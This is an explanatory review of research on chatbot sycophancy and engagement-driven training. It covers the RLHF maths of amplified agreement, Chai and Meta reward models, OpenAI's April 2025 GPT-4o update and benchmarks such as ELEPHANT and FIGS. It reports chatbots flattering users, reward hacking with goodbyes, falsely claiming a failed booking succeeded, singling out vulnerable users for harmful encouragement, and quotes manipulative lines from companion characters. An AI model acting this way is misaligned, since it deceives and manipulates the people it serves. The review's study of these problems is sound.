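Diminishing returns alone can't explain why six comments would do worse than three. Srinivasan also analysed two billion Reddit posts and found that people posted far more in the month after their first popular post, and that the increase was about the same whether that post had received just over 20 upvotes or more than 500. So the first bit of attention seems to matter most. That could explain why six comments would do little more than three, but for six to do worse, the extra comments must have done some harm,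 such as making the whole set look fake. Diminishing returns may also have weakened the effect of the awards, because Oda and colleagues only chose contributions that already had some upvotes and comments.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Srinivasan counted new posts over a week and ignored comments, while Oda and colleagues mostly counted comments over 12 hours. A cleaner test would give authors the same relevant comment, randomly label it as coming from a person or a bot, and follow their posting for several weeks.

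Even a clear increase in posting would not be evidence that approval had changed anyone's beliefs or self-image. People might post another cat picture because replies are fun, without thinking any better of the picture or themselves. None of the three field studies included questions about recipients' beliefs or self-image. Fogg and Nass came closer by asking people to rate their own performance, but those ratings covered only one task.

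None of these experiments covers an app like SocialAI, where every follower is a bot and the user knows it. The Reddit and Weibo results may not apply there. A bot comment on Weibo can draw in other people, which can't happen when nobody else sees the post. On the other hand, people who choose an app full of bots may enjoy bot replies more than the average Weibo user does. Researchers could test whether the replies keep users posting by randomly varying how many each user gets.

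## How chatbots come to be tuned for engagement

The bots in Srinivasan's Reddit experiment were friendly because they were instructed to write something short and positive. Commercial chatbots follow written instructions too, but much of their manner comes from training that favours high-scoring replies. Whether a chatbot flatters people depends a lot on where the scores come from.

Claims that companies train chatbots "to please" or "to be addictive" often run together three targets:

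- replies that raters prefer, where the raters are people whom the company pays to compare replies
- replies that users rate well, for example with a thumbs-up or a heart
- replies that keep users talking or bring them back another day, whatever users think of them

Engagement tuning means training or designing a system to increase measures of use, such as conversation length, return visits or positive ratings. It includes paying raters to pick the more engaging reply, but not paying them to pick the more accurate one. The targets can conflict. Someone might highly rate a warm goodbye that ends the conversation, or argue for an hour with a chatbot they would rate badly.

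### Training on raters' preferences

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model that can already hold a conversation, and has four steps:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A rater picks the better one, usually following the company's guidelines.
3. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives any reply a score.
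4. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot can drift from the original model.

Most reward models assume that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores, $r_A - r_B$:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

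Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this process can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters pick a reply that agrees over one that corrects the user 55% of the time. Solving the formula for the reward gap gives $g = \ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$.

Training then looks for the rate of agreeable replies, $p$, that makes this expression as large as possible:

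$$p\,g - w\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model's rate of agreeable replies and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. The part in square brackets measures how far the new model has drifted from the original. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{g/w}$$

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the last factor is about 7.4. If the original model agreed half the time, the odds of agreement go from 1 to 1 up to 7.4 to 1, which is a rate of about 88%. The result depends heavily on the penalty and on the starting point:

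| Penalty weight | Original rate 50% | Original rate 10% | Original rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

So the trained model can be far more agreeable than the raters asked for. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief before training is harder to shift toward agreement. If raters had instead picked the correction 55% of the time, a penalty weight of 0.1 would have cut the rate of agreement from 50% to 12%.

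The example treats all agreeable replies as equally good, and all corrections as equally good, but real replies vary in quality, which can change the result. Suppose the chatbot has one way of agreeing and ten equally common ways of correcting the user. Raters prefer agreement 60% of the time over nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time over the tenth, brilliant one. Overall, they prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet its average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of the corrections, so light training would make the chatbot agree less.

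Shapira and colleagues suggest at least two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A reply that supports the user can feel kinder, and a rater who shares the user's mistake will think the agreeing reply is right. To see how often reward models have this bias, they tested several public ones on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

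They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Adding more candidates increased agreement when the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it when the model favoured correction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how strong the bias is in commercial chatbots, whose reward models are mostly private.

Not every reward model favours sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, asked a chatbot to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and had a reward model choose among up to 32 comments. With UltraRM, an open reward model, the chosen comments followed the user's opinion more closely as the number of candidates grew. With Starling-RM, they followed it less closely as the number grew. Starling-RM had learned only from AI-generated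 preferences, while UltraRM had learned partly from human ones. This may explain the difference, but Starling-RM is also the smaller model. A chatbot that Starling-RM's developers trained with it was still slightly more sycophantic than the model they started from.

### Training on what users do

Human raters are slow and expensive, and a company that wants people to keep using its product can learn from users' behaviour instead. The companion app Chai, whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, is an early case with published results. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model without any raters. They labelled a reply good if the user kept talking and bad if the user left. In some versions, they also labelled a reply bad if the user pressed the button for a different one.

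Irvine and colleagues left the chatbot unchanged. It wrote several candidate replies to each message, usually four, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. They report that in randomised tests on the app, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of new users still active after 30 days, by more than 30%. The 70% figure comes from the paper's abstract, but the largest gain in its detailed results is about 54%. The increase in retention is relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would have stayed without the reward model, about 13 stayed with it.

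One of their tests compared three reward models over a month:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether people came back. Each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between 12% and 30% is unlikely to be due to chance. A user can have a long conversation because they are struggling to get a decent answer, and then never return.

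When Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies users would give the top rating of four stars, conversations became only 1.2% longer, well within the margin of error. Training it to predict which replies would get at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding excellent ones. The study didn't measure whether the replies the model chose were more flattering. It shows that a company can tune a chatbot to increase use, but approval may have had little to do with the increase. Even an extra second's delay shortened conversations by 3%.

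Meta has tried training its chatbot on users' ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can put on Meta AI's replies. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained the chatbot on a mix of its scores and scores for helpfulness and safety.

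In a live test, the chatbot version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, or about 1.28 per thousand replies, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Both versions became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The chatbot also started saying goodbye. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. After training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training it to please users had made it worse at keeping them talking. In one conversation it kept wishing a user well while the user typed gibberish. Han and colleagues call the goodbyes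 reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger combine all three targets. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) describes these models as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The main reward comes from trained annotators, who rank replies by how engaging they are. One further model predicts whether a user will write back within ten minutes, and another predicts whether the user will give a thumbs-up. Meta found user behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward, so it uses these predictions to help select replies for the training data.

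Meta then tests each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. Of the eight versions it released between August 2024 and April 2025, seven raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users did with them. The other version had scored unusually well with the reward model, but active users engaged with it 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the chatbot too hard to score well with the reward model, and they now treat a very high score as a warning.

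### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, but noticed it only after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. An update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT ran on, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

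Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company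 blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes. Some of the trouble also seems to have started before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders were getting puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

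OpenAI does not say in either statement that it trains ChatGPT to prolong conversations. But it looks at "usage patterns" in its A/B tests, so how much people use a version can affect whether OpenAI releases it, even if no reward signal measures use. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's head of product declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, and that the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This target is evidence that OpenAI has a commercial motive to increase use, but the company could meet it in many ways besides changing what the model learns from.

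The evidence on what companies train on therefore differs by product:

| Product | Raters' choices | Users' ratings | Continued use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai (tests published in 2023) | Not used | Star ratings, in one test | Whether the user kept talking |
| Meta AI (test published in 2025) | Helpfulness and safety | Hearts | Not used as a reward |
| Meta's characters (to April 2025) | Main reward | Thumbs-up, to select training data | Quick replies, to select training data |
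| ChatGPT (April 2025 update) | Main signal not described | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Checked in tests before release |

### When only a few users reward bad replies

An A/B test compares averages, which can look fine even if a chatbot treats a small group of people badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training chatbots on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The simulated users wanted things like support for a bad habit, agreement with their politics or a ticket booking, and many rewarded replies that a careful adviser would never give. The chatbots learned to encourage harmful choices, agree with extreme views and claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking system had failed.

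In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training that maximises positive feedback is likely to produce this behaviour, because a chatbot gets the most positive feedback by giving each user what that user rewards. Standard tests of sycophancy showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

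Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about the ticket to talking users out of the trip.

No real people took part, and the researchers designed the feedback so that bad behaviour would be rewarded. The experiments therefore show that training on user feedback can produce a chatbot that exploits a small minority of users, but not how often this happens in real products. How much this matters in practice depends on how many users reward replies that harm them and whether the chatbot can identify those users.

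### Features that hold users or bring them back

A companion app can also try to keep people when they decide to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o pose as a user of six companion apps. In each app, it held 200 conversations, exchanging four messages with a character before saying goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37% of the characters' responses used emotional tactics to try to keep the user from leaving. Some complained that the user was leaving too soon, while others pleaded, hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, never used these tactics.

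De Freitas and colleagues argue that Flourish differs from the other apps because it has a different purpose. That is plausible, but one wellness app is weak evidence, and the audit can't show whether a company wanted its characters to cling. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its developer had published a method for training chatbots to keep conversations going. Some of the clinging could come from the characters, many of which users create, or from the fiction in language models' training data.

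To test whether these messages work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered either with a polite farewell or with one of five tactics taken from the apps. After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.9 messages. The most effective line was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

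The declaration of need, the closest of these to an approval signal, did much less than an appeal to curiosity. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made people more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more. The hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Anger also seems to have played a part in the first experiment, since some people stayed to tell the chatbot off, while others stayed to be polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after one of the five tactics, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave.

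These tactics could drive users away in the long run. When 1,137 other people read one of the exchanges and imagined being the user, the plea raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. The hint made no detectable difference, with a score of 43. A company that used only the hint would get the largest effect with little sign of a backlash. But the experiments measured a single goodbye, and the Chai results show that longer conversations don't necessarily bring people back.

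Other features are meant to keep a conversation lively or start a new one. Meta's characters can send an unrequested picture when the model predicts that it will enrich the chat, and Nie and colleagues report that generating images significantly increases engagement. An app can also send an unprompted message such as "thinking of you", which gives the user a reason to open the app. Streaks, which count consecutive days of use, instead penalise the user for skipping a day.

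An affection score, which rises as the user spends time with a character, comes closest to synthetic social approval. It makes the character's warmth depend on what the user does, as reward learning requires, but it rewards using the app, so someone could earn a high score without saying anything kind, clever or true.

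## How excessive approval is defined and measured

Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update, users had rated it well and a few testers had expressed doubts, but the company had no test for sycophancy. To build one, researchers have to decide how much approval is excessive.

Most early tests looked for factual sycophancy, which means going along with a false claim because the user seems to believe it. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user who says that Nice is the capital of France, an error that is easy to check. Researchers can measure this by adding a user's opinion to a question and checking whether the answer changes.

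In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied social sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. This kind of sycophancy can't be identified by checking facts. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you." A test that looks for agreement would miss this reply because it contradicts the user, but the reply still approves of what the user did and may be what they hoped to hear.

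A model can be prone to one kind of sycophancy, social or factual, and not the other. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models with *ELEPHANT*, a set of standard tests for social sycophancy, GPT-4o scored high and Google's Gemini scored lowest. An earlier study of factual sycophancy found the reverse.

Both definitions depend on the word "excessive", which is hard to define. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions that must all be met: the user gives a cue, such as an opinion; the reply shifts towards the user; and the shift makes the reply worse. The third condition does the most to separate excessive approval from ordinary agreement, but with personal advice people often disagree about whether a reply got worse.

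### Warmth, politeness and deserved praise

Sycophancy depends on what a reply endorses, not on how warm or polite its tone is. "Your conduct was justified" can be sycophantic even when it reads like a legal opinion, and a friend can be very warm while telling someone to apologise. Praise is deserved when it fits what the person did, however much it pleases them.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that separately scores whether a chatbot's judgements follow the evidence (seven rules) and whether it responds properly to the user's feelings and choices (three rules). Suppose a user believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. Agreeing would be sycophantic, but a physics lecture that ignored the humiliation would also fail. A good reply would say firmly that the earth is not flat while responding kindly to the user's humiliation.

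Another of their examples is a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help drafting a complaint. A good reply acknowledges the frustration, explains that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent, and drafts a factual complaint. Praising the team lead's exceptional leadership would break a rule even if the chatbot got the question of intent right. If the team lead then shares a message in which the colleague admits it was deliberate, the chatbot should change its view and agree, because there is now evidence of intent.

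### Three hard cases

Suppose a grieving user writes that their father would still be alive if they had visited that morning. A chatbot can say that it is sorry, and that it makes sense to keep thinking about that morning, without judging who was to blame. "Nothing you did could have changed it" is a factual claim that the chatbot may have no grounds for. Most people would forgive a friend for saying it, and it does little harm unless the cause of death still matters to someone, as it would if a faulty heater had killed him. If the user instead insists that the hospital killed their father, agreeing without evidence would be plainly sycophantic.

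The same words can be sycophantic or accurate depending on what the user did. If a person who has left a violent partner asks whether leaving was wrong, "You did what's right for you" is a good answer, and it would be a mistake to weigh both sides carefully. The chatbot has heard only one side, but it can support leaving based on that account without diagnosing the partner with a personality disorder. If the account turns out to be false, the approval was undeserved, but it came from false information rather than flattery.

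Whether approval is excessive depends on what the person asked as well as on the quality of their work. For example, a beginner might share a first poem that has one good image and a lot of clichés. The image deserves praise, but calling the poem a masterpiece would be flattery. A reply that only praises the image is harder to classify. That may be all the beginner wants if they are sharing the poem for fun, but if they asked whether to pay to enter it in a competition, not mentioning the clichés would mislead them.

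### The action endorsement rate

Cheng and colleagues didn't try to settle each case like this. They compared how often models and people approve across thousands of cases. Their measure is the action endorsement rate:

$$\text{action endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that affirm}}{\text{replies that affirm} + \text{replies that do not affirm}}$$

For most of the data, GPT-4o classified each reply as explicitly affirming the user's action, explicitly not affirming it, implicitly affirming it, or being neutral or irrelevant. A reply that helps with a plan without commenting on it counts as implicit affirmation. The formula leaves out implicit and neutral replies.

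In Study 1, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 11,587 queries from three datasets. The first contained general advice questions. The second contained posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and others decide whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the community had found the poster at fault, and the models had to judge the poster either at fault or not. The third contained statements about harmful acts, such as deceiving someone or forging a signature.

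| Dataset | Queries | People's endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open advice questions | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts judged "at fault" | 2,000 | 0%, because of how the posts were chosen | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts | 6,560 | No human comparison | 47% |

In one Reddit post, a user had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. The top commenter said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

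The paper's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49% is best read as 49 percentage points, and is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47 from the three datasets. In one dataset, people endorsed 39% of actions and models endorsed about 87%, which is 48 points higher but 123% more often. For the Reddit posts, a relative increase is undefined because the human rate is zero. The 47 is the models' endorsement rate, with no human rate subtracted.

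The formula also leaves out most replies. The counts in the 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues make it possible to put them back. For the open advice questions, the result is:

| Stance towards the user's action | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirms | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly does not affirm | 19% | 3% |
| Implicit or neutral | 68% | 72% |

Models openly approved about twice as often as people did, while people openly withheld approval about six times as often as models did. In Stanford's (2026) article on the study, lead author Myra Cheng says that by default AI advice "does not tell people that they're wrong".

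Across all replies, models explicitly endorsed about 10% of the harmful acts and explicitly declined to endorse about 12%. The other replies were implicit or neutral. GPT-5 took a clear stance in only 8% of cases. The 47% figure for harmful acts is therefore not the share of those acts that models endorsed.

Cheng and colleagues had good reason to exclude the unclear replies, because two human annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a clear reply was affirming but only 49% of the time when they had to use all four categories. When the researchers added implicit approval to the count, every model still endorsed more than people did. When they counted only explicit approval as a share of all replies, two of the smaller models fell slightly below people on advice questions.

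The judge's instructions can also affect the result. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reuses the measure but adds wording to the instructions to correct misclassifications. Under these instructions, criticising someone else doesn't count as challenging the user, and a reply about only the user's feelings is neutral.

### Whose judgement to compare with

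Reddit's voters are an odd standard for everyone else's behaviour, because they are strangers who don't have to face the person they judge and may upvote a harsh comment for being funny. The human answers to the advice questions also came mostly from Reddit. About 61% were top-voted comments from r/LifeProTips, a community for practical tips, and only 39 of the 3,027 came from professional columnists.

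The zero in the Reddit dataset is also partly a result of how the researchers selected posts. They chose only posts where the top comment said the poster was at fault, so none of these comments could endorse the poster. Another group of equally strict people would sometimes have sided with the poster. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have produced a score of 50%. The 51% alone therefore can't show whether the models were flattering posters or judging badly.

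For *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues designed a test that relies less on Reddit's opinions. They took 1,591 conflicts in which the community had sided with the poster, had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view, and asked models to judge both versions. On average, the models told both people they were not at fault in 48% of conflicts, compared with the 25% expected if each verdict were a coin toss. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for a small Llama model.

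This is better but imperfect evidence of siding with the user. Sometimes neither person is at fault, and the two permitted verdicts didn't include that option. A story can also change when someone else tells it. In one pair, a sensible person might clear both the 15-year-old, who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother, who describes a much-needed night out with coworkers.

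The choice of baseline led to an exchange in *Science* in July 2026. In a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted the study's main findings but questioned the comparison with people. According to excerpts quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect ordinary social life, where people also flatter each other. Friends might well have endorsed more than 39% of the actions.

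Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role a chatbot is playing. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. They added that the results held when they used judgements from paid online workers. They left open whether close friends would be more or less approving than strangers.

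Their defence works well for someone who asks a chatbot "Was I wrong?" to get an outside view, but less well for someone who wants comfort after a bad day rather than a stranger's verdict. Using paid workers also doesn't address Meng's main point, because they are strangers too. But if friends do turn out to be just as flattering as chatbots, the chatbots' approval would be normal without being any more accurate.

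Cheng and colleagues left out of their experiments on users a condition in which the chatbot takes no side, because people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. For example, if someone explains that they plan to ignore their sister's calls and asks how to word a message, a chatbot that drafts the message without objecting has treated the plan as reasonable. Counting only explicit approval therefore probably misses some of the approval that users perceive.

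### Later benchmarks and newer models

The models in Study 1 are old by now, as the tests ran from March to August 2025. Later work mostly uses ELEPHANT, which starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. Besides the test with two sides of a conflict, it measures three ways of protecting a user's face. On the open advice questions, the average rates were:

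| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Giving indirect advice | 84% | 21% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the situation | 88% | 60% |

Some of this validation is ordinary kindness. For example, one reply to a mother who wanted more confidence in making friends described her feelings as "completely normal". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such a reply can be helpful, so a high score isn't always a fault. They put more weight on the posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, but comfort can be appropriate there too.

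GPT-5, which OpenAI had said was designed to be less sycophantic, improved on GPT-4o in some respects. When users were at fault, GPT-4o was indirect 87 percentage points more often than people, and GPT-5 was indirect 25 points more often. The share of conflicts in which the model cleared both sides fell from 40% with GPT-4o to 22% with GPT-5. But GPT-5 was more likely to accept users' unsupported assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The two models had almost the same action endorsement rate on Study 1's advice questions, at about 91%.

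Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four newer models and found that it matters how people reach them. Researchers usually test models through an API, a direct link between programs, but the public mostly uses websites and apps, where companies can add their own instructions. Klem and Peters sent the same Reddit conflicts through both routes. The percentages below combine all four ELEPHANT measures:

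| Model | API | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic on the website than through the API, so studies that use only the API may underestimate the sycophancy the public encounters. Companies' added instructions are a plausible cause, but the study couldn't identify the cause. DeepSeek was less sycophantic on the website because of a single measure. It told both sides of a conflict that they weren't in the wrong in 82% of cases through the API but only 43% on the website. DeepSeek-V3 had done so in 65% of cases in the original ELEPHANT tests, so newer models don't always do better. These are raw rates with no human comparison, so they can't show how much of the approval was excessive.

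Broader comparisons over time don't show much progress either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found a small, statistically insignificant upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. Every model gave more considerations in favour of the user's position than against it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports low average sycophancy in Gemini models, which fits Gemini's good results in ELEPHANT. However, the scores came from a single AI judge.

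*FIGS* is a tougher test because its simulated users push back. They send five messages, reacting to each answer, and may repeat a request or appeal to their own experience. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the eight widely used models they tested tended to give in under sustained pressure. Telling the models to put accuracy first made their replies cold and dismissive instead. The test can't show how often this happens in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that a DeepSeek model had already failed.

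## Effects on beliefs and moral judgement

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans to test whether people discount approval from chatbots that side with users too often. If they do, the approval might do little harm. In each experiment, some participants got a reply taking their side in a personal conflict, and others got a reply saying they were at fault.

### Advice about personal conflicts

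In Studies 2a and 2b, participants read one of four stories adapted from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined having posted it. Reddit users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the posters. In one story, the poster shares the news of a pregnancy with relatives at Christmas, three weeks after the poster's sister-in-law had a miscarriage. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of Christmas.

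Participants then read an AI-written reply to the story. The sycophantic reply assured the poster that they were not in the wrong and had handled things as carefully as they could. The critical reply called the announcement inconsiderate and said it could have waited. Participants wrote a message to the other person in the story, then rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making things better or changing their own behaviour.

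In Study 3, each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The conflicts closely resembled one of four situations, such as leaving somebody out or upsetting a friend by talking about a new relationship. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both had to be polite and empathetic.

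In all three studies, people who got the sycophantic replies felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. The table gives the differences between the two groups on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Study | Participants | Conflict | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Imagined | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| 2b | 801 | Imagined | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
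| 3 | 800 | Real | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Differences in points are easier to interpret than percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. In Study 3, the difference of 1.04 points is 25% of an average of about 4.2. If the scale ran from 0 to 6, the same difference would be 33%.

Each of these results is very unlikely to be due to chance. In Study 3, which had the smallest effects, the 95% confidence interval was 0.81 to 1.26 points for feeling in the right and 0.22 to 0.75 points for the fall in willingness to repair. The effects may have been smaller there because people already had a view of their own conflict, but Study 3, unlike the others, also used a conversation instead of a single reply.

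Cheng and colleagues also analysed the messages participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. This is the closest the research comes to measuring behaviour. But the analysis was exploratory, and people may apologise more or less readily when the conflict is their own and someone will read the message.

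### Why the missing neutral group matters

None of the three studies had a group that got a neutral reply, so the results mix the effect of approval with the effect of disapproval. The 1.04-point gap in Study 3 could have arisen because the sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves, because the critical one made them less sure, or both. The experiments show that people are less willing to apologise after approval than after criticism, but not whether approval makes them less willing than if they had never asked a chatbot.

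Study 3 also can't show that approval made anyone's judgement less accurate. The critical chatbot had instructions to condemn the user whatever the story, and some participants had probably done nothing wrong. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point because Reddit users had found fault with all four posters, but those users represent only one online community.

### Who gives the approval, and how warmly

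In Study 2b, Cheng and colleagues told half of the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had. Participants who were told it was a person trusted the writer more and rated the same reply more highly. But the label did not significantly change how much sycophancy affected their judgement of the conflict. Each combination of label and reply had only about 200 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

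The older experiments that found people reacted less strongly when they thought they were dealing with a computer mostly measured sociable behaviour. A reply about a quarrel also contains reasons, and a good reason can persuade people whether a person or a computer wrote it.

A friendly tone made no detectable difference to people's judgement either. In Study 2a, half the replies sounded like a close friend and half were neutral and machine-like, but the verdict had much the same effect in both styles. So making a chatbot sound colder is unlikely to solve the problem if it still takes the user's side.

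Participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In Studies 2a and 3, they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again, and across the three studies they rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

Many participants also described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In Study 2b, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Apparent objectivity may make approval more persuasive, but people may also call an adviser objective because they have already accepted its verdict.

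### Political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, avoided the problem of the missing comparison group. They ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*:

| Participants | Topics | Models | What the researchers varied |
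|---|---|---|---|
| 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o | Whether the chatbot validated the user, challenged the user or had no special instructions |
| 1,019 | Abortion, immigration and universal healthcare | GPT-5 | The same |
| 1,183 | A political issue | GPT-5, Claude and Gemini | Whether the chatbot validated or challenged the user, and whether it gave facts |

A control group talked with a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their position and how certain they were of it.

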